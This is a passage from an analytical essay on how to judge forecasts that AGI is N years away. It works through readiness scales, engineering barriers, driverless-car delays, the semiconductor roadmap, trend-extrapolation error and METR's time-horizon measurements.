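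Mihály Héder argued in *From NASA to EU* (2017) that the scale became less concrete and less sophisticated as it spread beyond the space programs NASA had designed it for. NASA's level 7 requires demonstration "in a space environment", which is a fairly definite test. The European Union's version requires demonstration in an "operational environment", which applicants for research money have an incentive to interpret generously. The scale also leaves out whether a technology will be obsolete by the time it is finished, and gives little indication of whether anyone will want it.

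### Readiness levels for AI

Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo adapted the scale to AI in *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021). They pointed out that a celebrated paper or a high benchmark score doesn't mean a system is ready for use. Their main change was to rate each technology several times, at increasing degrees of generality, and plot readiness against generality. Readiness was high for narrow abilities and lower for broader ones.

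A claim about a technology's readiness level needs to specify the task. Shops sell robot vacuum cleaners, so household robots are at level 9 for cleaning an uncluttered floor. They would be at a much lower level for tidying any room in any house, and lower still for doing all the work of a housekeeper. "Household robots are at level 9" is therefore true or false depending on which task the speaker means. Similarly, a company can truthfully say that its AI is in commercial use and then imply that a far more general system has reached the same stage.

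The 2021 ratings are out of date because people now use a single large language model every day for many different tasks. The method still works, though. A chatbot can be at level 9 for drafting letters even though nobody has shown that it could run a company.

*Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin et al., 2022) proposes another version for teams that build such systems. It runs from level 0 to level 9 and separates a proof of principle, at level 2, from a proof of concept, at level 4. For a proof of concept, a team has to try the technology on real data from a possible application, not only on the tidy datasets that researchers use. Projects can move back down the scale when a later stage reveals a problem. This seems sensible for software that learns from data, since a model that worked well in the lab may fail when the data change.

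Neither version settles how to rate AGI. Generality is part of the goal, so even an impressive narrow demonstration may leave out the critical function.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-5

In *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well below 0.1%. Bouchard argued that language models won't lead to AGI and that researchers will need a different approach, which nobody has identified yet. Bouchard thought it extremely unlikely that this approach would go from conception to a working AGI within seven years, even if someone discovered it soon.

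Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged the last step in the comments. He asked readers to imagine a prediction in 2018 that an obscure approach, which existed in little more than a paper or two, would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and be the subject of 40,000 papers within seven years. The new systems would also solve unseen problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, although AI systems in 2018 couldn't pass an eighth-grade science test. Byrnes wrote that most people would have called this absurd, and yet it happened. OpenAI published its GPT-1 paper in 2018 and released GPT-5 in 2025.

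Bouchard replied that the example fails whether or not language models are a path to AGI. If they are, seven years weren't enough, because GPT-5 isn't AGI. People who expect AGI soon mostly think it will take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. If language models aren't a path to AGI, their history shows that a lot can happen in seven years, but not that seven years is enough to reach AGI.

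Byrnes agreed that language models won't become AGI. He said he was using them only to show how fast an obscure method can develop, which makes seven years a reasonable guess for another method. Without better evidence he would start near 50-50. He accepted that the transition could well take longer, and said he wouldn't have objected if Bouchard had put the chance below 20%, only to near-certainty. Bouchard hadn't given a figure for this step, and conceded that calling it extremely unlikely was based on an intuition from watching the field.

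Byrnes and Bouchard both chose their examples with hindsight. Byrnes picked a method that succeeded, while many other obscure ideas from 2018 presumably failed. Bouchard offered slower cases, such as the four decades between the invention of backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, and AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made such networks popular. One fast case shows that near-certainty about slow progress is unjustified, but supporting 50-50 odds would require counting how many promising methods matured at each speed.

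They also counted from different starting points. Byrnes agreed that getting from a method's first obscure paper to an AI beyond human ability takes much longer than seven years. He was counting from the last obscure paper, after which the results are impressive enough for everyone to notice. Counting from there nearly always makes the wait look short, because most of the work is already done. That starting point is also hard to use in a forecast, since few people in 2018 could have told that GPT-1 would be the paper that mattered.

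Byrnes thought that a new method might now develop even faster than language models did, because researchers have far more computing power and better software. Another commenter, titotal, replied that engineers have optimized much of this for current methods, so a different one might run into new bottlenecks. Byrnes answered that some tools would carry over, such as JAX, a machine learning library that people also use for unrelated calculations. How much this helps depends on how closely the new method resembles current ones, which nobody can know in advance.

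The other question is whether today's language models are themselves a proof of concept for AGI. GPT-1 was a proof of concept for the more modest idea that a model trained to predict text can then learn other language tasks with little extra training. Four years later, that idea had matured into a public product, ChatGPT. The case for calling today's models a proof of concept for AGI is that a single model now does useful work in law, programming, medicine and mathematics. GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4 on the AGI score by Hendrycks and colleagues fits this view.

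Bouchard made the opposing case in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), arguing that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, not a large set of skills acquired inefficiently. On this view, a language model no more proves that general intelligence is achievable than a very tall ladder proves that people can reach the moon. One commenter on the earlier post objected that AI could automate all human labor without learning as efficiently as people do. Bouchard answered that scientists and journalists constantly meet new ideas, and that a system that can't handle novelty couldn't do their work.

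Expert opinion doesn't resolve this. Bouchard noted that about three-quarters of AI experts doubt that scaling up language models will produce AGI. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* pointed out that an expert who calls something "unlikely" may still give it at least a 10% chance.

The disagreement is largely about AGI's critical function. If AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter, then language models are a reasonable proof of concept for part of it, because they already do some of that work. If AGI requires learning as efficiently as a person, they aren't a proof of concept, no matter how many exams they pass. Bouchard's definition suggests that a proof of concept would be a system that can learn an unfamiliar skill from about as many examples as a person needs, even if it is slow and expensive.

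## Identified engineering barriers

Diallo's second criterion is that people know which major engineering challenges remain. An engineering barrier is a problem that existing, understood components and techniques should be able to solve. With an open scientific question, nobody yet knows what kind of solution would work. It is easier to estimate how long an engineering problem will take because people can draw on experience with similar projects, which they don't have for a discovery that hasn't happened. For example, a company that has built ten bridges can estimate how long the eleventh will take.

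### Where engineering ends

NASA has to draw a similar line when it plans a spacecraft. Bolcar, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan*, sort the problems facing a future space telescope that would search for signs of life on about 25 planets. Their definitions amount to three questions about each technology:

1. Has it already worked in operation, and would the new use leave its design and manufacture unchanged and expose it to nothing harsher? If so, it is "heritage".
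2. Is the use novel, or does it demand performance, form, fit or integration beyond what anyone has demonstrated? If any of these is true, it is "new technology".
3. Does the work need only existing, well-understood components, techniques and processes, used as designed or within their demonstrated capability? If so, it is "engineering".

To see a planet like Earth beside a star like the Sun, the telescope has to suppress nearly all of the starlight. Its optics must therefore stay steady to within a few picometers, far less than the width of an atom, for minutes or hours. This requires "ultra-stable" mirrors and structures around them. Bolcar and colleagues put both at readiness level 4 to 5, but they class the mirrors as new technology and the structures as engineering, so a readiness level doesn't show what kind of work remains. They class eight of the plan's 23 gaps as engineering, though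 they concede that the categories have no sharp boundaries and that classifying a gap always takes some judgment.

What NASA calls "new technology" is very different from an open scientific question. The mirror designers know what they need and have candidate technologies, but nobody has shown that any of them is steady enough. If Diallo's criterion allowed only what NASA calls "engineering", it would rule out almost every first-of-its-kind device. His example of a hopeless case is a technology that needs several breakthroughs in physics, so he probably means to exclude technologies that depend on open scientific questions and would accept one with a gap like that in the mirror design.

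### Why the list is a lower bound

People can list only the barriers they know about, and some stay hidden until engineers have solved earlier ones. Bolcar and colleagues write that challenges become clearer as the design matures, and that they will add new technologies to the plan. They also expect to drop some that prove unnecessary, so a list of barriers is strictly a lower bound only if everything on it is needed.

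The forecast error from an incomplete list of barriers depends on whether people can work on the barriers at the same time. Suppose a technology faces five barriers, and the time to solve each is exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 years, as in the earlier staged forecasts. If engineers have to solve them in sequence, the average total is 10 years.

If five teams work in parallel, the technology arrives when the last team finishes. With five teams at work, the first success comes after an average of 2/5 of a year. An exponential wait has no memory, so the other four teams still have 2 years each to go on average, and the next success comes 2/4 of a year later. Continuing in this way gives

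2/5 + 2/4 + 2/3 + 2/2 + 2/1 ≈ 4.6 years.

Three unlisted barriers would raise the total from 10 years to 16 if all the barriers are solved in sequence. If they are solved in parallel, the three add only 2/8 + 2/7 + 2/6 years, which raises the total to about 5.4 years.

That last figure is too low, because it assumes that three teams have been working from the start on problems nobody had noticed. If the three problems are discovered only after the first five are solved, and teams then work on them in parallel, they add 2/3 + 2/2 + 2/1, or about 3.7 years, for a total of 8.2. If each one can be discovered only after the previous one is solved, they add 6 years, for a total of 10.6. The original forecast of 4.6 years would then be less than half of that total, even though every estimate in it was right.

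### The planning fallacy

People also underestimate the work they do know about. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in 1979. It affects people's forecasts of their own projects, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took about 55. The usual explanation is that planners imagine how each step will go and leave out problems that aren't part of the plan, such as illness or broken equipment.

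The remedy is to set the plan aside and ask how long similar projects took. For example, Kahneman and his colleagues expected to finish a school curriculum in about two years. He then asked a colleague who specialized in curricula how other teams had done. The colleague said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

This comparison accounts for unlisted barriers because earlier teams also had to overcome barriers they hadn't listed. It works only if the forecaster includes abandoned projects and has a reasonable set of projects to compare with. Nobody has finished an AGI project, so the nearest large case is probably the driverless car, where well-funded companies also tried to make software do something most adults can do.

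### Driverless cars

In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none finished. Five completed a similar race in 2005, and in 2007 six drove through mock city streets among other traffic. These were good proofs of concept, and companies began investing heavily.

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo, which began as Google's car project, announced in 2018 that Jaguar would build up to 20,000 cars for it in the first two years of production. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

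In 2023, Steve Newman, whose question about AGI in the lab came up earlier, gave a plausible reason for the delay. Driving involves an enormous variety of situations, and a company meets the unusual ones only after its cars handle ordinary roads well enough to cover many miles. Some, such as snow, potholes and police directing traffic, were easy to foresee, but Newman knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Around the same time, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete.

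Waymo has kept finding new engineering barriers. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* recounts several. The company recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some passed school buses with their red lights flashing. In May 2026 it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets. In San Francisco, a power outage made its cars shut down, and they disrupted traffic during the Fourth of July fireworks.

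Problems with freeway work zones have been harder to fix. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025, paused in May 2026 after cars drove into work zones, recalled 3,800 vehicles and resumed in July. Potter (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars entered a closed work zone near Burlingame on November 5, and that another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic the next day. On November 11 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere else.

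Newman had listed construction among the obvious difficulties three years earlier, so construction zones weren't a surprise. But the term covers thousands of different arrangements of cones, signs, lights and workers. A forecaster can therefore name a barrier correctly and still have little idea how much work it will take to overcome.

Despite all this, Waymo now runs a real transport service. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo's own data show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The service covers 15 metropolitan areas, and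 remote staff help the cars in difficult situations. The fleet is still only about 4,000 vehicles. The new target of 20,000, reported in UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026), equals the number of Jaguars in the 2018 announcement.

Tesla is further behind, though it is growing quickly. In August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the cars in Austin appeared to be operating without supervision. Public rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began in Austin in September and in Dallas on November 19 (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026). Federal regulators opened an investigation into the Cybercab a day after its Austin launch (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).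 Tesla still supervises its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a November report on its round-the-clock service there (Amar Ujala, 2026).

Tesla had 1,507 vehicles on Texas's register of driverless vehicles in mid-November, and Waymo had 1,321. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) cautions that a registered car may not be carrying riders. In December Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* found it unclear whether that total included supervised driving.

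Brin's five-year forecast was therefore about three years too short for a driverless service in one area, and far too short for wide use. The Phoenix service opened to the public 13 years after the 2007 race, and in the 19th year the leading company still can't use freeways. This is only one case, and a fatal crash does far more harm than most software errors, so the 13 years don't transfer directly to a forecast for AGI. The case does show that rare situations can take many years to solve after the common ones look solved.

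### Three lists of what AI lacks

People who forecast AGI have drawn up lists of their own, and these differ in what kind of problem they contain. Bouchard, the skeptic who gave AGI by 2032 a chance of less than 0.1%, listed six unsolved research problems on the Effective Altruism Forum:

- planning tasks that contain many nested subtasks
- continuing to learn after training has ended
- learning from video
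- learning from few examples
- generalizing to unfamiliar situations
- reliability

Bouchard considers these to be problems in basic science. For example, AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, learned from 971,000 human games and then from 60,000 years' worth of play against itself, far more practice than any person could get. Since nobody knows how researchers will solve such problems, Bouchard declines to name a date. Bouchard thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, but finds it impossible to choose between 30 years and 120. This position is consistent, because a list of open scientific questions gives no basis for choosing a value of N.

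The AGI definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also works as a list, because its ten scores show where a model is weak. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It got zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 had, which supports Bouchard's point about continued learning. But the score for solving unfamiliar problems rose from zero for GPT-4 to 7 out of 10 for GPT-5, which is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's claim that language models have made no progress on any of the six. The scores don't show whether engineering could close these gaps.

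The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went further and estimated how long each gap would take to close. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. This is a narrower goal than AGI. Their "benchmarks and gaps" method starts from the date when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. It then adds the time needed to pass each milestone between RE-Bench and real work at an AI company. Each milestone is strictly harder than the one before, so AI has to pass them in order. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

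| Gap after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Unknown gaps | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

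The numbers are median estimates in months, at the pace of AI progress in 2024. They add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. The median of the total would be higher, since each gap has a small chance of taking much longer. Lifland's 80% range for month-long tasks, for example, runs from 2 to 144 months. But in the model, AI speeds up AI research along the way, which shortens the total.

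The last row is an explicit allowance for unlisted barriers. Few forecasts include one. It makes up 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. In the example with five barriers in sequence, three unlisted ones added 60%. Nobody knows which percentage is right for AI, but 9% is optimistic if driverless cars are a guide.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal objects that the gaps are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can validate them. titotal also found that Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores but hadn't used it in their simulation, which ran on saturation dates they had chosen directly. The forecasters said the curve had informed their choices, and agreed that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out of the model.

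Another critic pointed to a bias in how people sort abilities into benchmarks and gaps. Abilities that researchers can measure become benchmarks, which companies then train their models to do well on, while abilities they can't measure, such as judging which part of a messy problem matters, remain gaps. Progress is therefore likely to be faster on benchmarks than on gaps, and a forecaster who uses the first to estimate the second will be too optimistic. This objection is serious, especially for the rows where Lifland and Jurkovic had the least data. Lifland has changed his estimates in response to criticism, and in May 2025 he moved this method's median date from 2028 to 2030.

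Most of these gaps would count as new technology under NASA's rule, because in 2025 nobody had shown an AI system reliably doing a month-long software project. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that continued progress of the current kind will close them. Bouchard thinks it can't, and that no one knows what would close them. Their dates are far apart mainly because they classify the same gaps differently.

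### When a listed barrier falls

In 2025, skeptics used ARC-AGI-2 as a test of generalization, the fifth problem on Bouchard's list. In its colored-grid puzzles, the solver works out a hidden rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, which runs the test, released it in March 2025. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum the next month, a skeptic cited scores of 0% for a series of OpenAI models from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5. Others corrected some of these to around 1%, but even the best models scored below 5%. One commenter replied that scores might jump to very high levels within the next generation or two, as they had on other benchmarks. ARC Prize's listing for July 2026 includes a score of 92.5%.

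AI systems overcame the measured barrier in 16 months, but it is less clear whether they overcame the underlying one. The skeptic had said in advance that a high score would show some progress toward AGI but that even 100% wouldn't show that a system was AGI, so the result doesn't refute the whole position. It does refute the use of near-zero scores as a sign that AI wasn't progressing. Companies may also have trained their models on similar puzzles, which would raise the score more than general ability.

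A new test of the same ability can help to separate these explanations. In March 2026, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, in which the solver explores unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. People can solve every environment, but the best model at first scored about 0.5%, so skill at the grid puzzles hadn't carried over. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup. If the ability were still missing altogether, scores on each new test would stay near zero for a long time. The pattern fits a general ability that is improving but uneven, with some training aimed at whatever the current test measures.

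Newman explains such cases by saying that some problems become apparent only gradually. In the early days of computing, people assumed that a machine would have to master thinking before it could play chess. Then programmers built good chess programs that searched through possible moves, which showed that chess required much less than general intelligence. Newman thought the same had happened when GPT-4 did well on a biology exam. Each success shows that the task was a smaller part of intelligence than people had believed, so estimates of the remaining work rise even as progress is made. He concluded that forecasts based on current abilities are always likely to be optimistic, and that AGI was probably decades away.

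The argument explains why people who move the goalposts aren't necessarily cheating. But it gives no way to measure how much of the task is still hidden, and someone could repeat it after any achievement. Newman also used it in 2023 to explain why driverless cars weren't ready, and three years later they provide half a million paid trips a week. The hidden part of that problem was large, but Waymo solved enough of it to run a business on city streets. Newman warned that AI may master particular tasks unexpectedly early because they turn out not to need general intelligence.

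A forecaster who keeps dated versions of the list of barriers can check whether people are discovering barriers as fast as they solve them. If they solve three a year and discover only one more, the technology is getting closer, but if they discover three more, it isn't, however impressive the solutions are.

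## Known pathways

Diallo's third criterion is a known pathway, meaning a stated sequence of steps, based on existing knowledge, that would overcome the listed barriers. It is needed because a list of barriers doesn't show that anyone can overcome them.

This criterion has a strict reading and a loose one. On the strict reading, someone must be able to name a solution to each barrier. On the loose reading, a long record of steady progress is enough, because researchers who overcame every earlier barrier will probably overcome the next one too, even if nobody can yet say how. The strict reading would have ruled out many forecasts about computer chips that came true, but the loose reading will eventually lead a forecaster to extend a trend that has ended.

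### The colors on the chip roadmap

The semiconductor industry used both readings for years and recorded which one applied. In 1992 American chipmakers began publishing a roadmap of what the industry would need over the next 15 years, and their counterparts in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined them in 1998. For the 2001 edition, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), 839 experts started from Moore's law, the trend for the number of components on a chip to double every year and a half to two years, and asked what the industry would have to do to keep up with it. Many of the numbers in their tables, such as how fine the lines on a memory chip should be in 2010, therefore came from the trend. The experts then marked each number according to whether anyone knew how to manufacture chips that met it.

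By the 2007 edition, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007), there were four marks:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| White | Manufacturers have a solution and are optimizing it |
| Yellow | Experts have identified a solution and are confident that it will be ready in time |
| Interim | Available solutions fall short, but workarounds will let production start on time |
| Red | Nobody knows a solution that factories could use |

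A red number is based only on the trend. The 2007 ITRS describes red numbers as warnings and calls it a serious mistake to treat them as "on the road to sure implementation". It says the roadmap's targets can guide forecasts only where people know a solution or an acceptable workaround. This condition is close to the strict reading of Diallo's criterion.

Red covered two situations that mean very different things for a forecast. Sometimes the experts agreed that the industry would reach the value eventually, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any solution proposed so far. In other cases they agreed that the industry would never reach it, because a workaround would make the value irrelevant or because progress would end.

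### What happened at the wall

Chipmakers called the point where the red numbers began the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 roadmap warned that it could block further progress by 2005. The 2001 edition said the industry could reach it as early as 2003, because companies were shrinking their chips faster than planned and would run into the unsolved problems sooner.

The companies kept roughly to the 2001 schedule for 15 years, even though most of the red areas in that edition began within five years. The usual measure of progress was the half-pitch of a memory chip, which is half the distance from one metal line to the next. The 2001 and 2007 editions both give a half-pitch of 65 nanometers for 2007, 45 for 2010, 32 for 2013 and 22 for 2016. In 2016 Samsung began mass-producing memory chips with features of about 18 nanometers, though manufacturers' figures don't always measure half-pitch.

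The trend in line size held after 2001, but some others did not. The 2001 roadmap's example of rising speed was a microprocessor's clock rate, in gigahertz. By 2007 the roadmap had replaced it with "throughput", because clock rates had stopped climbing in the middle of the decade, when faster chips ran too hot. It had also changed the doubling time in Moore's law from 18 months to roughly 24.

Forecasts for particular new technologies did worse than the forecast for line size. The 2001 ITRS attached approximate dates to these four:

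| New technology | Date in the 2001 edition | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Better insulating material for transistor gates | Around 2005 | Intel sold chips with it from 2007 |
| Transistors with a new structure, such as the fin-shaped FinFET | About 2007 | Intel sold them from 2012 |
| A replacement for optical lithography | 2010 | Extreme-ultraviolet machines entered mass production in 2019 |
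| Silicon wafers 450 millimeters across | Around 2013 | Never adopted |

*Looking to the Future*, an article on the roadmap's last edition, noted that factories were still using 300-millimeter wafers in 2016, and they still do. The further away a technology was in 2001, the longer it was delayed: by two years, five, nine, and then indefinitely. Four items from a long document are too few to establish a rule, and the authors hedged some of the dates.

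According to its 2007 edition, the roadmap had also become a self-fulfilling prophecy to some extent, because companies measured themselves against it and it encouraged research. A forecaster who only extrapolates from someone else's data has no such influence.

### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The nine-year delay happened even though this technology had a named solution from the start. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon, a step called lithography, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The 2001 roadmap forecast that ordinary optical lithography would fall short at 45 nanometers, which was due in 2010. It listed extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers instead of 193, as one of the replacements.

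Research on EUV began in the mid-1980s, according to Yen's *EUV lithography*. ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, set up a small team in 2001 and shipped prototypes to research centers in Belgium and New York State in 2006, according to its *Making EUV*. The New York center made the first full-field test chips in 2008, and ASML shipped a pre-production machine in 2010. Mass production began only in 2019, eighteen years after the 2001 roadmap had put EUV about nine years away.

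According to Bits&Chips, the light source was by far the main reason for the delay. Engineers make EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. The light doesn't pass through glass, so they have to steer it with mirrors, which absorb much of it. If the source is weak, each exposure takes too long. The first prototype needed more than 21 hours to expose one wafer, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*. Nanowerk reported in April 2014 that the source was still at only 10 to 15 watts, while mass production needed at least 100 to 125 and the goal was 250. ASML announced 250 watts in July 2017, and its machines later reached 125 wafers an hour.

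Outsiders couldn't easily tell how far along the work was. The ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography* puts the light source's power at about 25 watts in 2012, but Nanowerk gave a lower figure two years later. Even near the end, the predicted dates were only partly right. Semiconductor Engineering's *Why EUV Is So Difficult* reported that Intel and Samsung were aiming for 2018 or 2019. Samsung met that target, but Intel didn't start mass-producing EUV chips until 2023.

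The engineers knew the barrier, the kind of solution and the number of watts they needed, but they had no demonstrated way to get from 10 watts to 250. The strict reading must therefore also require good reason to think that a named solution can reach the required performance. By NASA's rule for its space telescope, the source would have been new technology rather than engineering.

Chips kept shrinking in the meantime. Manufacturers stayed with 193-nanometer light, put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, and printed the finest layers in several passes. Samsung made its 2016 memory chips this way. The extra passes were expensive, so the industry still wanted EUV. But a forecaster who said in 2001 that chips would reach 22 nanometers by 2016 would have been right, unless they had also said that EUV would be the method. When there are several ways to reach a goal, the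 trend in progress toward it can be a better guide than the schedule for any one method.

### How well trends forecast

Chips are the most famous success of trend extrapolation, so they may give too good an impression of it. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, searched for studies that tested the method properly, by fitting a curve to part of the data and measuring its error on the rest. Their search returned 5,498 articles, of which 327 passed a first screening. Only 25 of those tested their forecasts this way and also described their methods and sources clearly.

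Some of the results are encouraging. Meng and colleagues compared cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs, and found that simple trend models were more accurate overall than experts. Both sets of forecasts underestimated how quickly costs would fall. Zhang and colleagues used data up to 2014 to forecast the number of transistors on processors through 2018, and every actual value fell within their predicted range. Cho and Anderson estimated the release years of battle tanks from features such as gun, weight and horsepower. Their best model was off by 3.3 years on average for tanks released between 1980 and 1994.

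Other studies found that a technology's performance often doesn't follow a smooth curve. Sood and colleagues examined 25 technologies, including batteries, printers and computer memory, and got better forecasts from a model in which performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. Forecasts for skyscrapers and passenger aircraft improved when researchers accounted for progress in components, such as concrete and engines.

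These tests are easier than most N-years claims. Many of the held-out periods last only three to five years. Eight of the 25 studies forecast counts of patents or scientific papers, which don't measure how well a technology works. Several studies introduced a new method and found that it beat the old ones, a result that authors have an obvious reason to look for. The tanks in Cho and Anderson's test had all been built, so the test couldn't show what the model would predict for a tank that nobody managed to build.

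J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond asked how large an error to expect from a trend forecast. According to Tsai and colleagues, Farmer and Lafond tested their model on 53 technologies, using six years of data at a time. The model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, changing each year by a fixed amount (the trend) plus a random shock. Suppose the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K. A forecaster estimates the trend by averaging the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead.

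The forecast can then go wrong in two ways. The τ shocks still to come add a variance of τK². The estimated trend is also slightly off, with a variance of K²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it has grown τ times as large, and its variance is τ²K²/m. Adding the two gives

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

Six years of data contain five yearly changes, so m = 5. For a forecast five years ahead, the bracket is 5 + 25/5 = 10, and the typical error is √10 times K, or about 3.2K. For twenty years ahead, the bracket is 20 + 400/5 = 100, and the typical error is 10K. Four-fifths of that variance comes from error in estimating the trend. With 30 yearly changes instead of five, the typical twenty-year error falls to about 5.8K.

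The same formula gives the uncertainty of a date. If costs fall by about 10% a year and the yearly shocks are also about 10%, an error of 10 times K equals nearly ten years of progress. A forecast of "twenty years away" based on six years of data would then mean twenty years, give or take ten. In their own example, Farmer and Lafond expected the price of solar panels to keep falling by about 10% a year, reaching a sixth of its 2013 level by 2030. But they gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

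The formula assumes that the underlying trend never changes. It therefore excludes the possibility that progress stalls, and gives only the minimum error to expect.

### When a trend is more than a curve

A trend is good evidence of a pathway when people know what drives it and can see that the drivers will last. Transistors shrank because companies kept paying for better lithography and had several ways to improve it. The trend had also survived changes of method, which suggests that it didn't depend on any one method.

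Clock speed had also risen impressively, but engineers foresaw a power problem that a forecaster looking only at the curve would have missed. The 2001 roadmap projected that within 15 years fast processors would use 25 times the power their packaging could handle, unless designers found a way to reduce it.

It also matters whether the curve measures the quantity that defines arrival. The half-pitch trend did, so getting from the trend to the arrival event required no further assumption. When the two quantities differ, the forecaster has to justify the step between them separately. Justifying that step is the main difficulty with the best-known trend in AI.

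### METR's time horizons

METR, the organization behind RE-Bench, times skilled people on tasks that mostly involve software and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
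| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The estimated pace depends on the start date. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. A shorter window detects a real acceleration sooner but gives a noisier estimate, and Farmer and Lafond's formula shows how much noisier.

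A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. METR's first estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon, in 2025, was about an hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, this fourfold gap means that 80% reliability on tasks of a given length arrives two doublings after 50% reliability. But the gap varies between models. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a nearly elevenfold gap. The 50% figure was a large advance, but the 80% figure was slightly below that of an earlier OpenAI model.

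METR calls time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that are too hard for the model. It has few that take a person more than a day or two, so its estimates are least certain for the newest models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 already ran from under two hours to more than 20.

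Still, if the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, it would need about 3.4 more doublings to reach a working month, or about 167 hours. At 89 days per doubling, a model would succeed at half of month-long tasks about 10 months later, in early 2027. At 196 days per doubling, it would take 22 months, until early 2028. Reaching 80% success would take another 6 to 13 months if the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon. The wait is short under any of these assumptions, which is the best argument for taking the trend seriously.

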